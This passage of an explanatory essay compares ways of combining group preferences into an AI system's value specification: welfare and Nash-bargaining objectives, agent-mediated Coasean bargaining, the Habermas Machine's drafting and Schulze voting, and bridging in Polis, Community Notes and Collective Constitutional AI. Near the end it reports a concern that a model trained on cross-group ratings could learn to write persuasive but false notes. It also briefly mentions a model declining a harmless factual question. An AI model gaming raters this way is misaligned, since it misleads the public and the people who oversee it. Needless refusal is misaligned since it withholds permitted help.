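| MMLU-Pro | TriAlign without the logarithm | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Full TriAlign | 80.5% | 80.0% |

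On MMLU-Pro, training without the logarithm raised the average but didn't improve the result for the worst-served group. But the logarithm doesn't always bring the groups close together. When users explicitly asked for a certain style, full TriAlign had the best average on MMLU-Pro (83.1%) and the best result for the worst-served group (75.7%). The gap between those figures was 7.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for a rival training method.

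The groups in this experiment didn't disagree about anything. Each question had a correct answer, and giving it to one group took nothing from another. The users were also personas written by a language model. So the results are decent evidence that using a logarithm in training can improve results for the worst-served group, but they don't show how well it works when groups have conflicting interests or values.

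*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) comes closer to real disagreement because it uses surveys of political and social opinion. The model estimates how likely people are to choose each survey answer. A central server sends these estimates to the groups, each group's own preference predictor scores them highly if they are close to that group's figures, and the server combines the scores into one reward. The method is federated, meaning each group's data stays with the group.

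APPA keeps a running record of how well the model has served each group and gives more weight to groups with poor records, rather than using a pure product or minimum of the groups' scores. A group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, APPA goes back to a plain average.

Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with the average and the minimum on three small models, using one survey dataset divided by country and another divided by US demographic group. APPA improved the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% over the average. But the minimum had a higher average score than APPA (0.823 against 0.780) when the smallest model predicted American opinion. When another model ranked the survey answers, the minimum did slightly better for the worst-served group (0.294 against 0.285) but had a lower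 average (0.434 against 0.499). APPA usually gave a better balance between the average score and the worst-served group's score, but a developer who cared only about the worst-served group would sometimes choose the minimum.

### Why most training objectives are not bargains

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a bargaining problem as an optimisation problem with several objectives and a reference point, which is the fallback if the parties don't agree. Most training methods have no such point. They measure rewards from whatever zero the developer happens to use, so they maximise a welfare function rather than solve a bargaining problem.

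Zhong and colleagues, for example, add a constant to every reward to keep it positive. People's comparisons can't determine what the constant should be, since adding the same amount to two answers' rewards doesn't change which answer a person prefers. But the constant can change the result, as moving the urban clinic's zero point did in Dispute A. Suppose one policy is worth 1 to the first group and 5 to the second, and another is worth 2 and 3. The second policy has the larger product, 6 against 5. Adding 10 to every figure makes the first policy win, 165 to 156. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies.

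The ε in TriAlign doesn't work as a fallback either, because it only keeps the calculation stable and doesn't represent what any group would get without an agreement. If the hospital network trained its assistant on the product of the clinics' benefits in this way, the assistant would learn to split the hours equally instead of following the Nash division.

The developer could easily add a fallback to the formula by subtracting its value for each group from that group's reward before taking the logarithm. Identifying the fallback is much harder. If rural patients reject a proposed specification, they might keep the old assistant, get a different one, or get none. Leaving the fallback out suits a developer who acts as an impartial planner, but not one who needs the groups' consent.

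### Letting personal agents negotiate

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes leaving many disputes to AI agents that represent individual people. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce the result, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier thinks AI agents could make these steps so easy that people could bargain through them over noise, traffic and fumes all day without noticing.

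In his main example, the agent for a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then either pays the family and their neighbours or sends the truck the other way. If a woman in labour needs the road to get to hospital, the neighbours' agents drop the price to zero or even pay her to go through. Automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, would handle most enforcement.

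Krier also applies the idea to health insurance. An insurer's agent might offer a customer a lower premium if the customer's agent discourages them from buying sugary food, and a soft drink company's agent might respond with a discount on a healthier drink. On a flight, passengers' agents could negotiate over whether the crew serves nuts, so the airline wouldn't need one rule for both mild and life-threatening allergies.

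A property developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to find a price that every homeowner accepts. To stop one owner from holding out for a very high price, each owner could enter the lowest price they would take, and software could then make a single offer for the group. Krier also proposes taxing people on the prices they claim and making a group that blocks a project compensate those who lose out as a result.

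This is bargaining in a fuller sense than either simulation or training, even though nobody calculates a Nash product, because the parties can refuse a deal and keep the rights they started with. Agents would also need to negotiate well. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) train models to negotiate with each other.

Krier's proposal would reduce how much of a value specification everyone has to share. Each agent would obey the law first, then its provider's terms, and follow its user within those limits. Two patients who disagree about assisted dying could therefore have agents that treat the subject differently. But the hospital network would still need a common policy for its own assistant, and the clinics would still have to divide the same 100 hours.

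### Starting rights and unequal wealth

Krier concedes that agents can't decide who starts with which rights. If the truck's operator has a right to drive past, the family must pay the operator to stay away. If the family has a right to clean air, the operator must pay them. Bargaining can proceed in both cases, but different people end up richer. The initial rights can also change how the street is used in the end, because people with more money can offer more, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Krier would start from existing law and let democratic institutions change it. In Dispute A, that probably means accepting the clinics' current fallback.

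He also accepts that courts must enforce the agents' contracts, and that no outside power can force a government to keep its own promises. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make it harder for officials to cheat. The scheme doesn't cover some dangers, such as someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen. That person isn't seeking a deal, so the state has to forbid and prevent the release.

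The most serious objection is that rich people would win too often. Krier himself gives the example of a poor farmer who might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, even if the pollution does more harm than the factory's extra output is worth. A poor family might accept a small fee for diesel fumes that a rich family wouldn't tolerate at any price.

Krier suggests that governments could give people vouchers for a good AI agent, much as they provide public defenders, or give everyone a basic allowance of computing credits. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition and set a joint price for a factory's pollution. For questions about a community's values, agents could switch to a mode that gives each person an equal vote regardless of wealth.

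Vouchers would make representation more equal, but they wouldn't give the farmer more money or make him less desperate for a deal. Even a fair negotiator can leave a cautious client with less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes two parties who divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. One values each slice equally, while the other is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the cautious party a third of the pie. People who would be badly hurt if the talks failed have good reason to be cautious, and an agent that represented them faithfully would bargain cautiously too.

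Coalitions work better where many people face the same harm, since the factory then has to deal with all of them at once. Equal votes would remove the advantage of wealth entirely, but they would discard information about how strongly each person feels, and capturing that information was the main attraction of prices. Krier doesn't make clear which decisions should be settled by price and which by equal votes. He lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, yet in his example of the ugly building the owners settle it by price. If patients' agents competed for specialist hours, patients with money would want prices and many of the others would want votes, so the network would have to settle that conflict before any agent could bargain.

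## The case for deliberation: group statements written by AI

A bargain gives the nurse who objects to assisted dying one reason to accept the hospital's specification, which is that its terms are better than her fallback. Deliberative democrats think the network owes her a better reason. They hold that a collective decision binds people legitimately when it rests on public argument among free and equal citizens. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) attributes this view to the philosopher Joshua Cohen, among others. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises a demanding test set by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, under which a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. To meet that test, the network needs more than the nurse's signature. It has to offer reasons she could accept,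 and she has to be able to challenge them.

Deliberative democrats also think that discussion can produce options that nobody had in mind at the start. In Dispute B, one camp wants the assistant to answer every question about assisted dying, and the other wants it to refer every question to a clinician. If they talk, they may discover that the nurse mainly fears a frightened patient will hear an answer as a suggestion, while her opponents mainly want patients to know what the law allows. An assistant that explains the law when asked, but never raises the subject or recommends anything, might suit both camps. A bargaining rule could also have selected that policy, but only if somebody had already thought of it.

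The reform of the American system for allocating donor kidneys is a precedent close to the hospital case. In the early 2000s, critics questioned whether the system was fair to older patients and gave enough weight to medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the rules over many rounds of consultation and ended up with an algorithm that weighs ten variables. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the process took 20 years and that doctors and patient groups widely praised the result.

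Another difficulty, besides time, is that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation conflict with one another, according to the political scientist James Fishkin. An election gives millions of people an equal vote but doesn't make them discuss anything. A citizens' assembly gives people time to deliberate, but it includes only a few dozen or a few hundred of them. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine partly to see whether a language model could ease that conflict.

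### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a caucus mediator, one who meets each party privately before proposing something to all of them. A group usually has five members, and a round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
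2. A generative model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting procedure called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
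6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system drafts and selects again, this time using the critiques as well, and the members rank the revised statements. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, also report 16 candidates and add that the members ranked four winners at a time. The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues mentions 32 candidates, but only as an example, since the design works with any number.

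Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The generative model learned from statements that earlier groups had rated highly. The reward model learned from those groups' rankings, which the researchers broke down into pairs. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that the person prefers one statement to the other:

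P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and equal scores mean 50%.

If the system drafts 16 candidates for each of four winners, the group sees 4 of the 64 statements. The simulated vote discards the rest, so the reward model's mistakes affect which statements the group sees. The 2026 essay acknowledges that such a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and suggests letting members see and correct its predictions. The vote can also select only from what the generative model writes, and the essay acknowledges that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse, beyond excluding exact duplicates.

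For Dispute B, suppose the nurse and four colleagues take part, and the first winning statement reads:

> We believe patients have a right to accurate information about assisted dying. The assistant should answer their questions plainly and offer to put them in touch with a clinician.

The nurse writes in her critique that patients may take an answer from the hospital's own assistant as encouragement. A revised statement might then read:

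> We believe patients who ask about assisted dying should get accurate information about the law and palliative care. The assistant should never raise the subject itself or recommend a decision, and it should always offer to connect the patient with a clinician. Some of us think assisted dying is wrong, and the assistant should not suggest that all staff support it.

### The Schulze rule with three statements

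The three policies are Answer (the assistant answers every question), Explain (the revised statement) and Refer (a clinician handles every question). The Schulze rule first compares each pair of policies. Suppose two of the five members rank them Answer, Explain, Refer, two rank them in the opposite order, and the fifth prefers Explain to both of the others. Explain wins because it beats both Answer and Refer by 3 to 2. If the group had counted only first choices, Explain would have come last, since only one member ranked it first.

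The rule is more complicated when no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine people vote, and two of them think a partial answer is worse than either a full answer or none:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Answer | Explain | Refer |
| 3 | Explain | Refer | Answer |
| 2 | Refer | Answer | Explain |

Answer beats Explain by 6 to 3, Explain beats Refer by 7 to 2, and Refer beats Answer by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a circle. The Schulze rule breaks the circle by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. Refer's direct win over Answer has a strength of 5, but the chain from Answer through Explain to Refer has a strength of 6, so Answer ranks above Refer. Answer also ranks above Explain, because its direct win has a strength of 6 and the chain back from Explain through Refer has a strength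 of only 5. Answer therefore wins. When three statements form a circle, the rule in effect ignores the narrowest majority, which here is the five people who prefer Refer to Answer.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that very similar statements couldn't distort. A language model may well produce ten rewordings of Explain among its 16 drafts. If only first choices counted, supporters of Explain might split their votes ten ways and lose to a less popular policy. Under the Schulze rule, adding exact copies of a statement doesn't hurt its chances.

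Chooi and colleagues think this is the wrong property to want. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. They would restrict the choice to the proportional veto core, the options that no coalition can block when each coalition's blocking power grows with its size. A group with three supporters of assisted dying and two opponents could face a less extreme version of the same problem.

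### Why the team gave up welfare functions

The predecessor of the Habermas Machine scored statements instead of holding a vote. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also drafted 16 statements for each group. Their reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined those predictions into one score per statement, which could be their average, product or minimum.

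Their main system used the average. On questions that had divided a group, it produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of rounds. The researchers also secretly left some members' opinions out of the prompt. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. This is good evidence that the system responded to particular people's views and didn't just write generally appealing statements.

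When Bakker and colleagues compared three welfare functions, the average, the product and the minimum, they found no reliable difference in either the group's average agreement or the agreement of its least satisfied member. The 16 drafts may already have been conciliatory, leaving little difference between them. The sum and the product also rarely gave different results in Moore and colleagues' simplest scenarios. The choice of welfare function matters when the options favour different people, and a model that has learned to write agreeable statements may rarely produce such options.

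The move to rankings had another motive. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues point out that a welfare function assumes the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. They also note that people might gain by overstating their preferences. Suppose four members rate Explain at 5 and Refer at 4, while the nurse honestly rates Explain at 3 and Refer at 5. Explain wins by 23 points to 21. If she exaggerates and reports 1 and 7, Refer wins by 23 to 21. With rankings, Explain wins by 4 votes to 1 however strongly she prefers Refer. In the actual system, a model predicts the scores, so she would have to exaggerate in her written opinion, but the incentive is the same.

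A drawback of rankings is that they leave out how strongly people feel. The vote is still 4 to 1 even if the nurse regards Explain as complicity in killing and her colleagues barely care either way. Nash's rule takes account of how strongly each party feels without comparing one party's feelings with another's, whereas the Habermas Machine ignores strength of feeling.

A deliberative system contains an aggregation rule that somebody has to choose, so a hospital network that preferred discussion to bargaining would still have to decide how to count its members' rankings. The 2026 essay presents the rule as an advantage because it is explicit and a network could replace it with one that gave minorities more influence. That seems right, but it also means the network can't present the statement as simply the result of the discussion.

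### The 2024 experiments

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their studies included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

One experiment compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 six-person groups, the researchers picked one member at random to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's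 opinions or whether they included the minority view.

The machine's win over amateur mediators was modest, and neither side could use critiques. The result is weak evidence of how well the machine would do against a professional mediator who had an afternoon to work. Its main advantage is speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the humans needed several minutes.

Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three larger sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they simply liked whatever came last or whatever they had worked on, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then compare statements from a machine that had received the critiques with statements from one that hadn't. The groups ranked the statements from the machine that had received them higher.

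Participants' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side of a question, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in one of every five 3–2 groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise among 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests that the group statement caused the increase. The AI may not have been essential, however, because in an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

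Minorities had more influence on the text than on people's views. To estimate their influence on the text, the researchers represented the meaning of each opinion and statement as a list of numbers, which they used to place it on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. The measure of influence on the text covers only how far a statement leans for or against a proposal, so a statement on Dispute B could sit at exactly the right point on the line and still leave out the nurse's reason for objecting.

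For a more representative test, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people whom the non-profit Sortition Foundation had selected to match the UK population. Participants met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and all considered the same nine questions, without hearing from experts. Agreement rose by a similar amount. There was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, support for making asylum easier from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Deliberation may not change opinion on assisted dying either, because many people hold a settled conviction about it.

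The evidence is mixed on which component contributes most to agreement. The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues reports an ablation analysis, which removed components one at a time and found that the simulated vote contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. This supports the view that aggregation is central to the system. In the 2022 results, however, training the generative model on good examples improved agreement by more than three times as much as selecting among its drafts did (regression coefficients of 0.40 and 0.12). The two systems differed in several respects, and both used a model that is now several generations old, so a network building its own version would need to repeat the test.

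### Does it count as deliberation?

Palomo Hernández argues that a process in which people never argue with one another isn't deliberation. Group members write two short texts and rank two sets of statements, all in private. If they change their minds, they do so after reading a text that an algorithm selected because it predicted they would find it acceptable, and not because another member persuaded them. He thinks deliberation should give people room to reflect on what they ought to want, whereas the machine takes their preferences as an input and maximises support for its output.

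He also thinks the designers have misread Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to reaching agreement, but they needn't reach it, and any result must remain open to challenge. A machine built to produce agreed statements has failed if the parties can't be reconciled, although that may be the most honest result of a discussion. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can help deliberation but worries that a generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about people's practical autonomy.

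In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra makes the more practical complaint that the 2024 study measured whether people endorsed a statement, but not whether they came to trust or respect those who disagreed with them. He thinks democracy depends heavily on awkward face-to-face disagreement, and that a system which bypasses it is closer to "a consensus machine". This matters particularly in a hospital, where the nurse and her opponents will have to keep working together.

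One of Palomo Hernández's criticisms is out of date. He calls the system's standard of fairness utilitarian because the 2022 version maximised average agreement, but the 2024 version replaced the average with a vote in which everyone's ranking counts equally. Such a vote has a different fault, which is that a majority can still override a minority.

The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues answers objections like those of Palomo Hernández and Volpe, though it doesn't discuss either of them. It uses "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement can therefore report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people can accept an outcome because the process was fair even if they dislike its content. The machine's statements are proposals, which the participants criticise and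 may reject. People may also be franker in private, where nobody can judge them for their views. In the surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants felt they had influenced the outcome most of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The essay concedes that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy, and leaves open whether agreements can last without them.

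This answers the complaint about forced consensus fairly well. The last sentence of the invented statement on Dispute B, for instance, records a disagreement. But this doesn't answer the complaint that nobody argues. The comparison groups in the 2024 study read one another's opinions but didn't talk, so the study can't show that machine mediation is even as good as a conversation. The nurse's critique may change the statement, but nobody has to reply to it. She might endorse the revised text without learning why her colleagues think she is wrong, which fits poorly with the idea that a specification should rest on reasons she can accept.

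The network could easily fix much of this by having the group meet to discuss the revised statement before the final vote. The 2026 essay suggests that human facilitators could use the machine to write drafts. This would leave the arguing to people and use the machine only for drafting, which it has done better than amateurs.

### From public policy to the behaviour of an AI system

The published experiments with the Habermas Machine are about what the British government should do, and none addresses how an AI system should behave. Its designers propose using it for contracts, legislation, party platforms and university governance. The closest they come to a value specification is the kidney algorithm, which people negotiated without a machine.

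Others have asked the public about AI directly. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to design ways for the public to help shape generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams. One participant they quote recommended that someone deciding whether to end a pregnancy find support from people who would not push her into any of the options. This advice could almost serve as a rule for an assistant, and it would apply to assisted dying with few changes. Moats and Ganguly are wary of the programme as a whole, though. They find that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage forms of participation that start outside the technology industry. The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues also cites *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 project that aligned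 a language model with public input.

Using a group statement as a specification would be technically simple, because constitutional AI already trains models on written principles. The network could add the revised statement on Dispute B to its list. But the Habermas Machine experiments end when a group endorses a text, so they don't test whether people would also endorse the behaviour of an assistant trained on it. The five people who approved the statement may never have considered a patient who asks about assisted dying the day after a frightening diagnosis, or a teenager who asks on behalf of a grandparent. The network could show the group the assistant's replies to such questions and ask whether this is what they meant.

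A hospital network also has thousands of staff and patients, but the experiments used groups of about five. The 2026 essay suggests working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the text at every level, which is easier than checking a summary of a thousand opinions. The essay warns that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce short, bland statements.

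Layers could also erase a minority's view. If 30% of the network objected to assisted dying and the objectors were spread evenly, each table of ten would have three of them. If each table's statement then followed its majority, the second layer would receive 100 statements, all in favour. The outcome probably wouldn't be that stark, because the 2024 results suggest that the first statements would give the objectors some weight and the revised ones slightly more. But Tessler and colleagues measured those weights after one layer, so a network that used three layers would need to check how much of the nurse's objection was left at the end.

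## Ranking statements by support across opposed groups

The Habermas Machine drafts the statements that its participants vote on. In other systems, people write the statements, sometimes hundreds of them, and an algorithm selects which ones to put forward. Bridging-based ranking orders statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, whereas with a simple vote count the largest group would always win. The two best-known systems that use this method are Polis, a website for public consultations, and Community Notes, which attaches volunteers' corrections to posts on the social network X. Developers have since trained language models on data from both.

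### How Polis scores a statement

Participants in a Polis conversation vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but they don't have to vote on every statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues write in *Polis* that people are more likely to see a statement if it is new, if it might build consensus, or if their vote on it would help to locate them among the other participants. The software then reduces the table of votes to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike end up close together, and sorts participants into clusters, which are treated as opinion groups. The nurse in the hospital case would be grouped by her votes, without ever having to declare herself an opponent of assisted dying.

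The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for ranking the statements. For each opinion group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimated rates together. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted yet a rate of one half and reduce the effect of the first few votes. If a group's only votes on a statement are two against, its rate is 1/4. With twenty votes against and none for, it is 1/22.

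Suppose the hospital network's staff and patients form two opinion groups of equal size. They vote on whether the assistant should answer every question about assisted dying, and on the compromise under which it explains the law when asked but never raises the subject. With enough votes, the added 1 and 2 make almost no difference:

| Statement | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Average | Product |
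|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.18 |
| Explain the law when asked | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 0.27 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second ranks higher. The formula doesn't include group size. If the second group were a tenth of the network, total support would be 83% for the first statement and 58.5% for the second, but the products would still be 0.18 and 0.27. A small group that votes together can therefore keep a statement from scoring well even if everyone else supports it, which is what Polis's designers intended.

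### A product with groups as the parties

Polis's score has the same mathematical form as Nash welfare, the product of the parties' utilities measured from a fixed zero. Here the parties are the opinion groups, and a group's utility is its rate of agreement. Polis, which people usually class as a deliberation tool, therefore ranks statements with a formula from bargaining theory. Like Nash welfare, the score gives extra weight to the group with the lowest utility, which here is the group that agrees least.

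Polis doesn't measure a fallback, though, so it doesn't compute a bargain. It averages votes within each group, then multiplies the averages across groups. If it multiplied individual votes instead, with 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing, a single dissenter would bring the product to zero. But because only groups are multiplied, a minority that the clustering fails to detect has no factor of its own.

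Multiplying support across groups is a design choice, and other platforms have chosen differently. Remesh, which the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually starts from groups that the organisers specify, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposed using technology of this kind to align powerful AI systems with what people want, but took no firm position on which aggregation rule to use.

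Ranking statements by the minimum of the groups' approval rates can give a different result from ranking them by the product. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that 60 people approve in a population split into groups of 70 and 30. The minimum is largest when 60% of each group approves, which means 42 people and 18. The product is larger when all 30 members of the small group approve and only 30 of the large group do (0.43 against 0.36). For a fixed number of supporters, Polis, which uses the product, ranks highest the statement with equal numbers from each group, while Remesh, which uses the minimum, ranks highest the one with equal rates. In a hospital with 30 objectors and 70 others, Polis would rank a statement supported by 30 people from each group above one supported by 60% of each group, even though most of the 70 don't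 support the first statement.

Blair and colleagues mainly object that both platforms rely on a single division of people into groups. They tested Polis's method on approval votes from two French presidential elections. In the 2007 data, 47% of voters, from across the political range, approved of the centrist François Bayrou, yet the method ranked him 11th of 12 because of where the clusters happened to fall. The ranking was also unstable when votes were missing, and people in a typical Polis conversation cast only about 15% of the possible votes. When the researchers hid votes the way Polis's routing would, the order at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the order from the full data.

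Their alternative uses each of the other statements to split people into those who approved it and those who didn't. They measure a statement's support in both groups and average the results across all the splits. In one version, the score depends on how often pairs of the statement's supporters disagree about the other statements. These scores ranked Bayrou first and were much more robust to missing votes. They depend on the other statements reflecting real divisions, so many off-topic statements would distort them.

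### The public constitution of 2023

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write principles for a language model. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI and recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

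The votes produced two opinion groups. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers went down the Polis ranking until they had 95 as well. The last statement they included had a score of 0.723. With two groups, that score requires about 85% agreement in each, or 95% in one and 76% in the other. No statement could qualify with less than 72.3% agreement in either group, however popular it was in the other. The researchers then merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

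About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained a public model on the public's constitution and a standard model on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a widely used test. The two models scored about the same in general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people found them about equally helpful, though the standard model did slightly better on harmlessness. The public model explained why scientists accept that the moon landing happened when asked whether it was fake, while the standard model declined to answer.

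This is good evidence that a developer can train a model on publicly chosen principles without making it less capable. It is much weaker evidence about bridging. The study compared the public's principles with a company's, and nobody trained a third model on the statements with the most total support. Those statements might have been similar to the ones chosen for bridging, because the participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 points apart. Huang and colleagues also included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. They acknowledge that those trade-offs need much more human input, and that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles.

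### How Community Notes allows for viewpoint

Community Notes doesn't sort people into groups. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which *Community Notes by X* gives as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all these ratings in the formula

predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

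The global mean accounts for how generous raters are overall, and the rater term for how generous this rater is. The product of the viewpoints captures how well the note suits the rater's side. It is positive if the note and rater lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The algorithm infers the sides from who has agreed with whom. The note term is the appeal that remains after accounting for the other terms, and X uses it as the helpfulness score.

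Suppose the global mean is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Twenty people rate each of two notes, 18 from one side and 2 from the other:

| Note | Average rating from the 18 | Average rating from the 2 | Overall average | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Even-handed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |

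For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) puts the thresholds at 0.40 or more for "helpful", which means X shows the note to everyone, and −0.08 or less for "not helpful". So X would show the even-handed note and leave the partisan one unresolved. The partisan note would have passed under the majority rule that X used until February 2022, which required only 84% of raters to call a note helpful.

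The thresholds don't decide every case today. According to Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo's *Community Notes* (2025), X now runs five versions of the algorithm for different regions, languages and topics. Some of them make it easier to publish a note where few people take part. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings. The real calculation pulls the terms towards zero and leaves out some raters, including those who persistently disagree with the consensus.

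In the simple example, the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the global mean. Community Notes therefore adds the two sides' support, whereas Polis multiplies it. If the hospital's two statements were notes with average ratings of 0.90 and 0.20, and of 0.60 and 0.45, their terms would be 0.35 and 0.325. The divisive statement would rank slightly higher, though neither would reach 0.40. The resemblance to Nash welfare is therefore specific to Polis, not a feature of bridging in general. Community Notes corrects for one side turning up in greater numbers, and it relies on a high threshold to keep divisive notes out.

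### Training models on cross-group approval

If an algorithm can score a text for its appeal across viewpoints, a developer can use that score as a reward when training a language model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include members of X's Community Notes team, proposes this under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how various kinds of rater would judge a draft note. The system would then calculate the note term that those ratings imply, and training would push the language model towards drafts with a higher one. A draft that one side liked and the other disliked would earn little reward.

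Li and colleagues see two ways this could go wrong even if it works as designed. The model might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seemingly neutral but false, since raters can't check everything. It might also learn a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well. Their main safeguard is that only people rate the real notes, so the model's predictions never determine what the public sees.

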